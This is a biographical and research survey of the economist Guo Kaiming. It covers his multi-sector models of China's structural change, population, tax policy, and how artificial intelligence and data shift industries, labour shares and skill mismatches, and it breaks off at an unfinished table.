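# Guo Kaiming: career and research of a Chinese economist of structural change and artificial intelligence

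## Education, posts and co-authors

Guo Kaiming (郭凯明) is a Chinese macroeconomist at Lingnan College, the economics and business school of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. He builds mathematical models of how the mix of industries changes as an economy grows, and how that change affects the incomes of workers and capital owners. Nearly all his work is about China, covering its industries, ageing population, public investment and taxes. In 2019 he published *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Transformation and Labor Share* in Management World (管理世界), a Chinese journal of economics and management, and he has written about AI since.

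Guo came to study AI as another cause of the structural change he was already researching. Economists mostly explain shifts between industries through supply or demand, and Guo and Gong Liutang (2023) describe both approaches in *减税降费与产业结构变迁* (Tax and Fee Cuts and Changes in Industrial Structure). In supply explanations, relative prices change because technology improves faster in some industries than in others, or because capital becomes more plentiful relative to labour. In demand explanations, households change how they divide their spending as they grow richer. AI fits most easily under supply, because it reaches some industries sooner than others and often takes the form of machines that do what workers used to do. Guo and Gong list a 2019 paper of Guo's, evidently the one on AI, among the supply explanations, alongside a 2008 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Veronica Guerrieri.

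Surveys of AI and inequality now cover many of the same topics as research on structural change. In *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等* (How Advances in AI Affect Inequality), Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) list five factors that together shape how AI divides income between capital and labour: automation, capital deepening, complementarity between tasks, the Baumol effect and the creation of new tasks. Capital deepening is an increase in capital, such as machines, per worker. The Baumol effect is the tendency of industries with slow productivity growth to become relatively expensive and account for a growing share of spending and employment. Both concepts were standard in research on structural change well before anyone applied them to AI.

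### The economic terms

Structural transformation is the shift of output and employment between agriculture, manufacturing and services as an economy grows. Economists can measure an industry's share of output in quantities (its real share) or in money at current prices (its nominal share), and the two can move in opposite directions.

The labour share is the part of national income, or of an industry's value added, that workers receive. The national share is an average across industries, weighted by their size, so it can change when some industries grow relative to others (structural transformation) or when machines replace workers in factories (automation). If workers receive 40% of value added in manufacturing and 60% in services, and the two industries are equally large, the national labour share is 50%. If services then grow to 60% of the economy, it rises to 52%, even though no firm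 has changed how it divides its income. Lu Guojun, Cui Xiaoyong and Wang Dihai (2023), in *自动化技术、结构转型与中国收入分配格局的演化* (Automation, Structural Transformation and the Evolution of China's Income Distribution), find that both processes affected the labour share in China, which fell and then recovered over about two decades. In their model, automation is the main cause of the fall and structural transformation is the main cause of the recovery.

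The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly the ratio of two inputs or goods responds to a change in their relative price. If the elasticity between machines and labour is 1, firms use 1% more machines per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of machines. Here, the two are called complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

The value 1 is a dividing line because it settles who gains from capital deepening. Guo and Gong use a standard production function with a constant elasticity. With competitive markets, and leaving taxes aside, it implies that

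capital income ÷ labour income = constant × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is capital, L is labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. For their simulations they set σ at 1.25 in manufacturing and 0.75 in services. Doubling the machines per worker then multiplies the ratio of capital income to labour income by about 1.15 in manufacturing and by about 0.79 in services. From an even split, the workers' share would fall to roughly 47% in manufacturing and rise to roughly 56% in services. The sign of the effect thus hangs on a number that is hard to pin down. Guo and Gong take the services value from published estimates, but for manufacturing they only observe that the elasticity is usually higher there, and choose 1.25.

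A separate elasticity applies between the products of different industries. Guo and Gong set it at 0.25, which makes manufactured goods and services strong complements, meaning that buyers want them together and hardly swap one for the other. If goods become 10% cheaper relative to services, buyers take only about 2.7% more goods relative to services, so spending on goods relative to services falls by about 7.6%. Workers tend to move toward the industries that gain spending, so technical progress in an industry can move workers out of it.

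Guo traces such effects with multi-sector general equilibrium models, in which several industries and households interact through markets to determine prices, wages and quantities together. The model in the tax paper has two industries, each with a representative firm that rents capital and hires labour at market rates. Households spend their income on the two products, and the government spends its tax revenue on them as well. In equilibrium, households and the government buy everything that each industry makes, and the two industries use all of the economy's capital and labour. The economist then changes one thing, such as the tax on wages in one industry, and solves the model again.

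The work is worthwhile because a policy's first effect often leads to others. A lower tax on wages in one industry draws workers in, but it also lowers the price of that industry's product and changes what people spend on it, so capital may move to the other industry. Such results hold only when the elasticities lie on the right side of some threshold. A simulation shows how large an effect could be under the chosen values, but it does not measure what happened in the Chinese economy.

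### Training and posts

According to his Sun Yat-sen University profile, Guo earned a bachelor's degree in management at Nanjing University's School of Business, where he studied from September 2003 to July 2007, and then completed a doctorate in economics at Peking University's Guanghua School of Management in July 2012.

Before taking an academic post, he worked from July 2012 to August 2013 as a principal staff member, a civil service rank, at the Development and Reform Commission of Shenzhen, the city's economic planning agency. He was a lecturer in the School of Economics at Jinan University in Guangzhou from September 2013 to December 2016, and joined Lingnan College as an associate professor in January 2017.

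The heading of his university profile gives his rank as professor, but the list of posts below it has him as associate professor "2017.01-present" and gives no date for a promotion. The list is probably older than the heading, since the newest publication on the profile is from July 2019. The profile lists no prizes or editorial posts.

He teaches introductory macroeconomics to undergraduates, macroeconomic analysis and policy to MBA students, and advanced macroeconomics to doctoral students.

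### Grants

Five research grants on the profile give a fair picture of what he set out to study.

| Funder | Subject | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Sun Yat-sen University | How the age structure of the population affects industrial transformation and upgrading | 2017–2018 |
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | Ageing and retirement policy during urbanisation | 2017–2018 |
| Chinese Ministry of Education | Population change, income transfers between generations and retirement policy | from 2018 |
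| Natural Science Foundation of Guangdong Province | How changes in the structure of infrastructure investment affect industrial upgrading and the distribution of income between factors of production | 2019–2022 |
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | How the size, age structure and quality of the population and labour force affect industrial transformation and upgrading | 2020–2023 |

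Four of the five projects are about population, and none has AI in its title. In three of them, Guo studies how a background change in the economy, such as the age of its people or the kind of infrastructure the state builds, affects the mix of industries. The Guangdong grant adds the distribution of income between factors of production, chiefly capital and labour, which is also the outcome studied in the 2019 paper on AI. For that paper, he had to change the cause to AI but could keep most of the analytical framework from these projects.

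The grant titles only roughly describe what the money paid for. In their paper on taxes, for example, Guo and Gong thank the National Natural Science Foundation for the 2020–2023 population grant.

### Co-authors

Gong Liutang has the most senior documented posts of Guo's co-authors. In June 2021 he was vice-president of Beijing Technology and Business University, a professor at the Guanghua School, where Guo had earned his doctorate, and director of Peking University's Key Laboratory of Mathematical Economics and Quantitative Finance. Besides the tax paper, he and Guo wrote a 2019 article with Yu Jingwen, its first author, in China Economic Quarterly (经济学季刊) on uncertainty about macroeconomic policy and corporate cash holdings. The article is somewhat unusual among Guo's publications because it is about company finances.

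Gong had also written about digital technology and jobs on his own. In *数字经济就业的特征、影响及应对策略* (Employment in the Digital Economy), Gong (2021) drew on work by Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo to argue that the digital economy complements highly skilled workers and replaces low-skilled ones, so that labour-intensive industries lose jobs and income gaps widen. He cited survey figures from 2019 showing that 56% of workers in China's digital economy had at least a junior college education, compared with 18% in the rest of the economy. The figures don't show how much of this difference the technology caused. Gong also warned that the supply of skilled people was adjusting more slowly than the structure of industry.

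Wang Yubing, Guo and Gong (2024) study a problem close to that last worry in *结构性就业矛盾、劳动时间配置与人工智能技术革命* (Structural Unemployment, Time Allocation, and the Artificial Intelligence Revolution), published in the Journal of Financial Research (金融研究). Structural unemployment is their English term for a mismatch between the skills workers have and those employers want. They are more hopeful than Gong was in 2021, concluding that AI eases the mismatch under certain values of the elasticities. In 2021 Gong wanted more digital infrastructure, meaning networks, data centres and similar shared facilities, in China's central and western regions, whereas in 2024 the three recommended it for households and for industries that employ mostly low-skilled labour. The paper lists two institutions, Lingnan College and the Guanghua School, and Wang, the first author, worked at one of them.

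Guo's main co-authors on structural transformation have been Yan Se and Hang Jing. The three published two articles in Economic Research Journal (经济研究), one in 2017 on what drove China's structural change during the reform era and one in 2018, with Yan as first author, on final demand and productivity growth. Guo and Yan also wrote together on fertility, inequality and the middle-income trap, in which growth stalls in countries that have escaped poverty but not become rich. Guo worked with Wang Tengqiao on public investment in infrastructure, which they argued in 2019 changes the mix of industries through both supply and demand.

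Chen Xilu, a more recent collaborator, took his first degree at Lingnan College and his doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He was an assistant professor at Lingnan from November 2021 to November 2024. His curriculum vitae lists an unpublished paper with Guo on total factor productivity, which is an industry's output from given amounts of capital and labour. Their model separates advanced from traditional manufacturing and modern from traditional services, because differences within manufacturing and within services are often larger than those between the two sectors.

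## Research on structural change, population and public policy

Before he wrote about AI, Guo developed a method he still uses. He sets the parameters of a multi-sector model so that it roughly reproduces Chinese data, then changes one factor while holding the others constant.

Guo, Yan and Hang (2020) compare China and India from 1995 to 2009 in *生产要素禀赋变化对产业结构转型的影响* (How Changes in Factor Endowments Affect Structural Transformation), which shows the method most clearly. Their full model matches most of the sector shares in the data to within about one percentage point. They then hold one force after another at its 1995 level and take the difference each step makes as that force's contribution. They report that the order makes little difference.

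### The price effect

Much of what happens in these models happens through prices. For two industries, manufacturing (M) and services (S), Guo and Gong use the formula

P_M·C_M / P_S·C_S = [ω/(1−ω)] · (P_M/P_S)^(1−ε)

where P is a price, C is the quantity bought, ω is a fixed weight on manufactured goods, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two products. The left side is spending on manufactures relative to spending on services. In this version buyers don't change their spending pattern as they grow richer, so only prices can shift it.

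Suppose that buyers spend equal amounts on manufactures and services, that ε is 0.5, and that the relative price of manufactures halves. The relative quantity of manufactures rises by about 41%, which is not enough to offset the lower price. The ratio of manufacturing to services spending falls to 0.5^0.5, or about 0.71, so manufacturing's share of spending drops from 50% to about 41%, and some workers and capital move into services. With an ε of 1, the spending shares would stay at 50%, and with an ε of 2, manufacturing's share would rise to two thirds.

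Guo, Yan and Hang estimate the elasticity of substitution between the products of agriculture, industry and services by finding the value that best fits the sectors' shares of value added. They get 0.147 for China and 0.161 for India. At the Chinese value, the halving in the example would lower manufacturing's share to about 36%.

Capital deepening works through the same channel, because more plentiful capital lowers costs most in the sectors that use it heavily. In China, it lowered industry's share of value added by 5.9 percentage points between 1995 and 2009 and raised the services share by 6.4 points. The exercise behind these figures also holds capital's share of each sector's income constant, so they combine the effects of both changes. Productivity growth added another 5.0 points to the share of services, where productivity grew most slowly. In India, productivity grew most slowly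 in agriculture, and productivity growth kept agriculture's share 3.4 points higher than it would otherwise have been.

Income growth mattered more for Chinese agriculture than any of these other factors. Changes in demand alone would have lowered agriculture's share of value added by 10.9 percentage points, slightly more than the actual fall of 9.6 points.

### Causes of China's structural change

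In their review *经济增长与结构变迁研究进展* (Advances in Research on Economic Growth and Structural Change), Wang Dihai, Li Xiawei and Gong Liutang identify the price effect and the Engel effect (the fall in food's share of spending as incomes rise) as the two main ways in which growth changes the mix of industries. In *Determinants of China's structural change during the reform era* (2018), the English version of their 2017 article in Economic Research Journal, Guo, Hang and Yan asked whether these two effects were enough to explain the shift in China's employment. Agriculture's share of Chinese employment fell from 70.5% in 1978 to 28.3% in 2015, while that of services rose from 12.2% to 42.4%. Over the same period, China opened to trade, invested an unusually large share of its income and kept barriers between rural and urban work. Guo, Hang and Yan therefore split each sector's employment share into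 six effects.

| Effect | How it changes a sector's employment |
|---|---|
| Baumol | Relative prices change, and spending shifts with them |
| Engel | Demand for food grows more slowly than income |
| Investment | Investment draws mainly on the industrial sector, the source of about 90% of investment goods since 1990 |
| International trade | Exports add to demand for a sector's products and imports subtract from it |
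| Factor intensity | Some sectors need more labour for a given value of output |
| Switching costs | Household registration, schooling and social security rules make it costly to leave farming |

The first four effects add up to the demand for a sector's output. The last two multiply that sum, because they determine how many workers a given amount of output employs. Trade can reverse the price effect. In a closed economy, a sector whose output becomes cheaper tends to lose workers when ε is below 1, but in an open economy it may gain export orders and hire more.

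Using data for 1978 to 2011, Guo and colleagues traced agriculture's high share of employment to three of the six forces: the low income elasticity of demand for food, farming's heavy use of labour, and switching costs. Technical progress, investment and trade explained comparatively little of the gaps between the three sectors' employment shares. The finding concerns why so many people worked on farms, and it doesn't rule out a larger role for the other forces in moving them off.

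The switching-cost estimate is probably the weakest of the six. The model has only one kind of worker and treats any wage gap between farming and another sector as a cost of switching. If factory workers earn more because they have more schooling, part of that estimated cost is a difference in skill. The comparison with India improves on this by separating high-skilled from low-skilled labour. In that version, changes in market barriers lowered agriculture's share of low-skilled labour in China by only 1.1 percentage points between 1995 and 2009. The barriers rose before 2003 and fell afterwards, so the two changes largely offset each other.

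### Population and fertility

Guo's work on population began while he was a doctoral student. In *性别偏好与人口转型* (Gender Preference and the Demographic Transition), Guo and Yan (2011) asked why birth rates fall once a country reaches a certain level of development. In their model, capital accumulation and technical progress narrow the productivity gap between men and women, and so the wage gap. Parents' preference for sons depends on the wage gap, so it weakens, and a daughter adds more to the family's well-being. In their simulations, fertility falls when the preference weakens markedly. The model has no shift between industries, but it takes the same approach as Guo's work on structural change, in which an economic change alters a relative return and households respond.

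Guo and Yan returned to fertility in a 2017 article in China Economic Quarterly, which connected it with inequality and the middle-income trap. Guo, Yan and Li Shuanglu (2021) then combined Guo's two subjects, structural change and fertility, in *结构转型、生育率选择与人口转变* (Structural Transformation, Fertility Choice and Demographic Transition).

### Final demand and the service content of investment

In their 2018 article in Economic Research Journal, Yan, Guo and Hang linked structural transformation and productivity growth to the structure of final demand. Final demand is spending on consumption, investment, public use and exports, excluding what firms use up in production. Its structure matters because each kind of spending buys a different mix of industries' output. In a hypothetical economy where manufactured goods make up 25% of consumption and 75% of investment, raising investment from 30%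 to 40% of total spending would raise manufacturing's share of spending from 40% to 45%, even if prices and household habits stayed the same.

The content of investment can also change. A new factory needs software, design and engineering as well as machines and buildings. Guo, Hang and Yan (2021), in *Servicification of investment and structural transformation*, published in China Economic Review, called the growing service content of investment goods "servicification". They fitted a model to China from 1981 to 2014, then reran it without the changes in how the economy combines different sectors' products into investment goods. Those changes accounted for 33.1% of the fall in agriculture's employment share, 36.0% of the rise in manufacturing's and 31.5% of the rise in services'. The effect on services kept growing, particularly after 2000.

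The apparent contradiction with the 2017 article, in which investment had relatively little effect, comes from a difference between the two models. In the earlier model, each sector supplies a fixed share of spending on investment goods, so only the amount of investment can matter. The later model lets these shares change, and most of the new result comes from that change.

The change in composition may be more of a description than an explanation. In later work with Chen Xilu, Guo used a specification from the 2021 paper in which the sectors' weights in investment follow a steady trend. Such a trend can fit the data well without explaining why firms came to need more services.

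### Taxes and public investment

Guo has also applied the method to government policy. *Effects of Infrastructure Investment on Structural Change and Productivity Growth in China* (Guo and Wang, 2020) uses it to study public infrastructure investment. The tax paper with Gong shows in more detail how the elasticities determine the outcome.

Suppose the government cuts the tax on capital income in manufacturing. Manufacturers use more capital and their products become cheaper. Buyers then want more goods, which takes more workers, but each unit of output needs fewer workers because firms have replaced some of them with machines. In the model of Guo and Gong, workers move from manufacturing to services on balance if

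a_M·(1−k)·(1/ε − 1/σ_M) + a_S·k·(1/ε − 1/σ_S) > 0

Here σ_M and σ_S are the elasticities between capital and labour in the two industries, a_M and a_S measure how strongly output responds to capital in each, and k is manufacturing's share of all capital. The condition always holds when σ_M and σ_S are both larger than ε, the elasticity between the products. A cut in the tax on wages in services draws workers into services and, if a matching condition holds, moves capital to manufacturing. When its condition holds, either tax cut makes manufacturing more capital-intensive and raises services' share of employment.

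Guo and Gong simulated four cuts with their chosen elasticities. The changes are in percentage points.

| Tax cut | Manufacturing's share of capital | Services' share of employment | Manufacturing's real output share | Services' nominal output share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income in manufacturing | +13.1 | +11.3 | +4.2 | +12.5 |
| Wages in services | +6.9 | +18.5 | −2.7 | −8.0 |
| Both of these | +19.8 | +29.1 | +1.5 | +4.6 |
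| Business income in manufacturing | +6.7 | −7.0 | +6.8 | +20.0 |

The first two cuts reinforce each other in moving workers and capital, but their effects on output shares largely offset each other. A cut in manufacturers' business income tax, by contrast, favours neither input. It draws both capital and workers into manufacturing, which reduces employment in services.

The numbers are large because the simulated tax changes are large, so the direction of each effect is more useful than its size. In the first case, the tax factor on capital in manufacturing, relative to services, falls from 1.5 to 0.5, far more than an ordinary reform would change it.

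Tax cuts also work through demand by moving income from the government to households. When households' share of income rises from 60% to 90% in the simulation, the share of spending on high-quality and service-type products rises by 16.0 points. About 12.5 of those points arise because households spend a larger share of their money on these products than the government does. The other 3.5 arise because households shift their spending toward these products as they grow richer. The first effect depends on the assumption that the government spends 75% of its money on basic and traditional products, and it would disappear if the government spent its money as households do.

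Guo and Gong recommend larger cuts in taxes on manufacturers' business income, capital income and high-skilled wages, and on wages in services. They also recommend broader cuts that raise households' share of income. The model supports these cuts as a way to change the mix of industries. It provides less basis for judging whether the gain would be worth the lost revenue, which in the model pays only for government consumption.

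### Productivity within manufacturing and services

The price effect runs in opposite directions in the two halves of Chen and Guo's working paper *The Effects of Sectoral TFP on China's Structural Transformation and Growth*. Chen and Guo count mining and construction as manufacturing, which they split by level of technology. They class shops and schools among traditional services, and finance and software among nontraditional services. From 2003 to 2020, total factor productivity grew by 3.05% a year in high-technology manufacturing and by 3.50% a year in traditional services, but fell by 0.64% a year in nontraditional services.

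Chen and Guo estimate an elasticity of substitution of 1.680 between the two kinds of manufacturing, which makes them substitutes. Productivity gains in high-technology manufacturing drew spending towards it and raised its share of manufacturing value added by 7.90 percentage points. The estimate for the two kinds of services is 0.207, which makes them complements. Productivity gains in traditional services made them relatively cheap, and buyers spent the savings on nontraditional services, raising the nontraditional share by 10.85 percentage points.

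The 7.90-point contribution is the difference between two runs of the model. High-technology manufacturing's share rises by 2.14 points in the full model and falls by 5.76 points when the industry's productivity is held constant. The share actually rose by 7.67 points, so the full model misses most of the rise it is meant to explain. Chen and Guo think this is because they treat productivity and market barriers as independent, when better technology probably also attracted capital and reform. A second version of the model, which matches the sector shares exactly, gives similar productivity effects, which makes the result more credible.

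### How much depends on the elasticities

| Elasticity between | Value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Products of the three sectors in China | 0.147, or 0.206 with trade included | Estimated by Guo, Yan and Hang |
| Manufactured goods and services | 0.25 | Set by Guo and Gong on the basis of published estimates |
| Low- and high-technology manufacturing | 1.680 | Estimated by Chen and Guo |
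| Traditional and nontraditional services | 0.207 | Estimated by Chen and Guo |
| Sectors' products within investment goods | 1 in the 2017 article, 0 in the later paper | Assumed by Guo, Hang and Yan; estimated by Chen and Guo |

The values for the products of broad sectors differ but are all far below 1, so the direction of the price effect between those sectors seems fairly certain. The value for investment goods is much less certain. Chen and Guo note that a longer series of Chinese data may give a positive number instead of zero.

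The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is harder to judge. In the tax paper, the direction in which workers and capital move doesn't depend on whether this elasticity is above or below 1, provided it exceeds 0.25 in both industries, but the division of income within an industry does. Guo and his co-authors assume that the elasticity is exactly 1 in the 2017 article, the comparison with India and the paper with Chen. Under that assumption, capital deepening can shift income between industries, but it can't by itself change the share of an industry's value added that goes to its workers.

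## Artificial intelligence in Guo's research since 2019

In a 2019 paper in Management World, Guo studied how AI changes the mix of industries and workers' share of income. Of the five publications that Sun Yat-sen University selects for his profile, it is the only one he wrote alone.

Guo treats AI as a general technology that many industries can use, like electricity. Pan Shan, Gai Qing'en and Hu Lianyi (2026), in *人工智能、职业技能结构与产业结构转型* (Artificial Intelligence, Occupational Skills and Industrial Transformation), credit the 2019 paper with the idea that AI has spillovers like those of infrastructure and can therefore affect every industry. A spillover is a benefit to people who did not pay for it. For example, a port helps exporters who put no money into it, and an image recognition method developed for hospitals may later help factories find faulty parts.

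Pan, Gai and Hu cite the 2019 paper and a 2022 article by Guo and Wang Yubing for the view that AI and digital technology change the industrial structure. They say this happens because the effects differ between industries and between stages of production.

Guo was also studying ordinary infrastructure at the same time. In November 2019, Guo and Wang Tengqiao reported that infrastructure investment between 1981 and 2017 had raised the growth of labour productivity in China but slowed the rise in services' share of the economy. They described how this investment affects the mix of industries through prices, incomes and the demand for investment goods. Demand for investment goods probably matters for AI too. A data centre needs a building, chips and electrical equipment before anyone can use it, so a construction boom may support manufacturing even if AI later moves spending towards services.

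### The two parts of the labour share

Written out for two industries, the weighted average that makes up the national labour share is

labour share = v_M·λ_M + v_S·λ_S

where v is an industry's share of total value added and λ is its own labour share. AI can change all four numbers, and the changes may offset each other.

In the earlier example, manufacturing and services were equally large and had labour shares of 40% and 60%, so the national share was 50%. If AI cuts manufacturing's labour share to 36% and nothing else changes, the national share falls to 48%. If services also grow to 58.6% of value added, the national share returns to about 50%. The national share can therefore stay stable despite a loss for workers in manufacturing.

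AI's effect on manufacturing's own labour share depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose that AI takes the form of machines and that σ is 1.25, the value Guo and Gong chose for manufacturing in their tax paper. Machines per worker would then have to rise about 2.3-fold to lower the labour share from 40% to 36%. If σ were 0.75, the same increase would raise the labour share from 40% to about 47%.

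The growth of services depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between the two industries' products. In the earlier example of the price effect, the relative price of manufactures halved, and services reached 58.6% of spending with an ε of 0.5. The table gives the results for other values of ε, with manufacturing's labour share held at 36%. The calculations use shares of spending as shares of value added, which is correct if firms buy nothing from each other.

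| ε | Services' share of value added | National labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.147 (the estimate for China's three broad sectors) | 64.4% | 51.4% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.0% |

The same technology can thus raise or lower the national labour share, depending on how readily buyers swap goods for services.

The effect also depends on which industry AI reaches first. Suppose AI cuts the labour share in services from 60% to 54%, leaves manufacturing's at 40% and halves the relative price of services. With an ε of 0.5, spending shifts towards manufacturing, where the labour share is lower. This shift adds to the loss within services, and the national labour share falls to about 46%. The hopeful case depends on AI making its largest gains in the industry that already has the lower labour share.

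### Housework and the skills mismatch

In their 2024 paper in the Journal of Financial Research, Wang Yubing, Guo and Gong add home production to the model. Home production is unpaid household work, such as cooking, cleaning and care, and they treat it as a sector that uses time and durable goods. They point out that earlier research on AI and structural transformation had mostly ignored both home production and structural unemployment.

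In their model, households divide the time of both high-skill and low-skill labour between paid work and the home. Paid work is in either skill-intensive industries, which rely mainly on high-skill labour, or unskilled-intensive industries, which rely mainly on low-skill labour. AI takes the form of smart machines in industry and smart durables, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, at home.

The model's households choose how to use their time, which determines how much labour of each kind is available to employers and so shapes the mix of industries. That mix determines which skills employers want, and so whether a household gains more from another hour of paid work or an hour at home. In the model, a fast change in the supply of labour can make the mismatch worse if AI develops slowly.

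AI in the unskilled-intensive industries eases the mismatch by raising the relative demand for high-skill labour. Smart machines first replace workers in these industries, making their products cheaper relative to those of skill-intensive industries. Buyers take somewhat more of these products, but not enough to keep all the workers in their jobs. Both kinds of labour then move to the skill-intensive industries, where high-skill labour has a comparative advantage, meaning its lead over low-skill labour is greatest there.

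A made-up example shows how moving both high-skill and low-skill workers between industries can still favour one group. Skill-intensive industries have 100 jobs, 60 of them high-skill, and other industries have 100 jobs, 20 of them high-skill, so 40% of all jobs are high-skill. If 20 jobs move to the skill-intensive industries and each industry keeps the same proportion of high-skill jobs, the overall share rises to 44%.

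This outcome requires a low elasticity of substitution between the industries' products and a high one between smart machines and labour in the unskilled-intensive industries. If buyers readily replaced skill-intensive products with the newly cheap ones, the unskilled-intensive industries could expand enough to draw workers in. If smart machines did not readily replace labour, better machines might increase those industries' demand for workers.

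Other work by Guo gives mixed support to the condition on products. The estimates for agriculture, industry and services are far below 1, as the condition requires. But each of these sectors contains both skill-intensive and unskilled-intensive industries, and Chen and Guo's estimate for high- and low-technology manufacturing is 1.680. If that figure roughly applies to skill-intensive and unskilled-intensive factories, the condition may fail within manufacturing.

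AI used at home affects the supply of labour. Smart durables do some of the housework, and an hour spent on the rest achieves less relative to the earnings given up for it. Both high-skill and low-skill labour therefore move from the home to paid work. Low-skill labour has a comparative advantage in housework, so more of it is at home to begin with, and its supply to employers rises relative to that of high-skill labour.

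Suppose high-skill people spend 20% of their working time at home and low-skill people 40%. With 100 people in each group, employers have the equivalent of 80 full-time high-skill workers and 60 low-skill workers. If smart durables halve the time spent at home, the numbers become 90 and 80, and the low-skill share of the paid workforce rises from about 43% to 47%. This again requires a high elasticity between the machine and the person. If people mainly responded to a better kitchen by cooking more, AI would free up much less time.

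More demand for high-skill labour and more supply of low-skill labour help only if the economy starts with too many educated people for its skilled jobs and too few workers for the rest. In 2021, Gong warned of nearly the opposite problem, that the supply of skilled people was lagging behind changes in industry. Both effects would worsen the mismatch in an economy short of skilled people.

They would also normally raise high-skill pay relative to low-skill pay, because employers would want more high-skill workers while more low-skill workers would be looking for jobs. AI could therefore both ease the mismatch and widen the wage gap.

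Wang, Guo and Gong derive the direction of each effect theoretically, under stated conditions, and do not estimate how many Chinese workers AI has moved or will move.

### Production and service jobs in manufacturing

A few months later, Pan Shan and Guo (2024) published *人工智能、岗位结构变迁与服务型制造* (Artificial Intelligence, Occupational Structural Transformation and Service-oriented Manufacturing) in China Industrial Economics (中国工业经济). They start from the fact that the share of service jobs in Chinese manufacturing employment is growing while the share of production jobs is shrinking. They regard this shift as common in the major economies as income per person rises. It resembles the growing service content of investment goods that Guo had studied with Hang and Yan, though here the services are jobs inside manufacturing.

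Pan and Guo find that AI speeds up the change if it favours production jobs and the elasticity of substitution between production and service jobs is below 1. "Favours" means that AI raises the productivity of production workers more, which is why manufacturers then need relatively fewer of them. In the formula that Pan, Gai and Hu later used for occupational skills, with equal wages, the ratio of one kind of labour to the other changes by a factor of

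g^(η − 1)

where g is the factor by which AI raises the relative productivity of the first kind and η is the elasticity of substitution between the two. Apply this to a factory with equal numbers of production and service workers. If AI doubles the relative productivity of production workers and η is 0.5, their share of jobs falls from 50% to about 41%. If η is 2, it rises to about 67%, because the factory replaces service staff with the production workers who have become so productive. The arithmetic is the same as for the price effect between industries, with kinds of labour in place of products.

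As this happens, manufacturing becomes more productive relative to services. In Pan and Guo's model, this keeps manufacturing's real share of output stable, though its nominal share and its share of employment can still fall. For a government that wants to keep a strong manufacturing base, a fall in factory employment is therefore an unreliable sign of decline.

Pan and Guo also consider AI that increasingly affects service jobs. The productivity gap between production and service jobs then narrows, which weakens the push towards service work. Higher productivity in services also partly relieves the Baumol effect. This case has become more relevant now that industrial robots are no longer the main example of AI. Pan, Gai and Hu note that robots mainly replace routine jobs, while large language models are gradually replacing cognitive work such as translation.

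### Data as an input

In August 2024, Guo returned to the division of income in a paper on data, *数据要素规模效应、产业结构转型与生产率提升* (Scale Effect of Data, Structural Change and Productivity Growth), also published in China Industrial Economics. Guo, Wang Yubing and Hang Jing (2024) add data to a standard multi-sector model as an input to production. Data can change the mix of industries by altering costs and prices, as capital can, but unlike a machine it is non-rival, meaning that many firms can use the same data at once without using it up.

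This creates a scale effect. Once the amount of data passes a certain level, output grows more than proportionally to the inputs, and the extra gain is larger in some industries than in others. Growth alone can then change the mix of industries, even if technology and input proportions stay the same and households don't change their spending pattern as they become richer. The usual explanations of structural change require at least one of these to change. Guo, Wang and Hang present the scale effect as an additional cause.

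They also identify a case in which data changes the direction of structural change and makes the economy more productive and more equal. This case requires a new industry that benefits more from the scale effect and uses more labour than a traditional one, and a large elasticity of substitution between the two industries' products.

That last condition, that buyers readily switch to the improved industry's products, is needed because the improved industry should grow. The paper on the skills mismatch has the opposite condition, that buyers are slow to switch, because AI helps there by pushing workers out of the industry it improves.

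Suppose workers receive 60% of value added in the new industry and 40% in the traditional one, the two industries are equally large, and data halves the new industry's relative price. With an elasticity of 2, the new industry grows to two thirds of the economy and the labour share rises from 50% to about 53%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the new industry shrinks in value and the labour share falls to about 48%.

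Guo's estimates for broad sectors are all far below 1, so the favourable case is unlikely when the choice is between goods and services as a whole. It is more plausible for narrower industries whose products compete directly, such as online and traditional shops.

### Policy proposals

Wang, Guo and Gong make four proposals, and their links to the model vary in strength.

| Proposal | Connection with the model |
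|---|---|
| Support and guide AI research for labour-intensive and unskilled-intensive industries | Speeds up the replacement of workers in the industries where it raises relative demand for high-skill labour |
| Promote AI in home production and increase demand for smart durables | Releases time for paid work; the three also expect it to expand domestic demand |
| Build more digital and other new infrastructure, and integrate the digital economy with the rest of the economy | Speeds up the spread of AI, provided the infrastructure serves unskilled-intensive industries and homes |
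| Plan for the skills the country needs and improve lifelong vocational training | Acts directly on the supply of skills, whether or not AI advances |

The first proposal is contrary to the common instinct to slow automation where low-skilled workers are most exposed to it. In the model, slow automation in those industries leaves too little demand for high-skill labour elsewhere. The argument depends on workers replaced by machines being able to move to other industries, which may not be easy for a worker in her fifties who has spent thirty years in a garment factory. Training would help, but none of the four proposals would transfer money to workers whose pay falls behind.

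The infrastructure proposal fits poorly with the 2019 description of AI. If AI spills over to every industry as infrastructure does, a government can't easily confine its benefits to the unskilled-intensive ones. A data centre can serve a bank as well as a garment factory. If both become more productive, relative prices change less and fewer workers move. Research on particular uses, such as machines for sewing or sorting, seems to suit the mechanism better than general computing capacity does.

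Pan and Guo also recommend more digital infrastructure, more research on AI as a general technology, support for manufacturers that expand into services, and reforms that make it easier for workers to change jobs. They propose using digital tools to integrate production and service work more closely. This fits the model if integration makes the two kinds of work depend more on each other, because AI moves jobs towards services only when the two are complements.

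Guo, Wang and Hang recommend different data policies for different industries. Where the local spillovers from data are strong, they favour larger subsidies or tax cuts, and regulation that encourages innovation. The usual economic case for such support is that a firm ignores the benefits its data brings to others, and so collects or shares too little. Where the spillovers are weak, they recommend stronger protection of data ownership or privacy and a moderate increase in redistribution.

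## How later studies used and tested the argument

Lu, Cui and Wang's model comes closest among later models to Guo's question about AI, industries and the labour share. They list his 2019 paper among earlier work on structural transformation. Firms in their model choose how far to automate.

The model has two industries, manufacturing (including mining and construction) and services. Each industry's output comes from a range of tasks, from simple to complex, and either machines or workers can do any of them. Workers have a greater advantage in complex tasks, so a firm gives machines every task up to a cut-off in complexity and workers the rest. If capital becomes cheaper relative to labour, the cut-off rises. Because of how the tasks combine, the machines' share of tasks equals capital's share of the industry's income, and workers receive the rest. Lu, Cui and Wang count the effect of changes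 in the machines' share of tasks as automation, and the effect of changes in the industries' shares of output as structural transformation. They report contributions in percentage points.

| Period | National labour share | Automation | Structural transformation |
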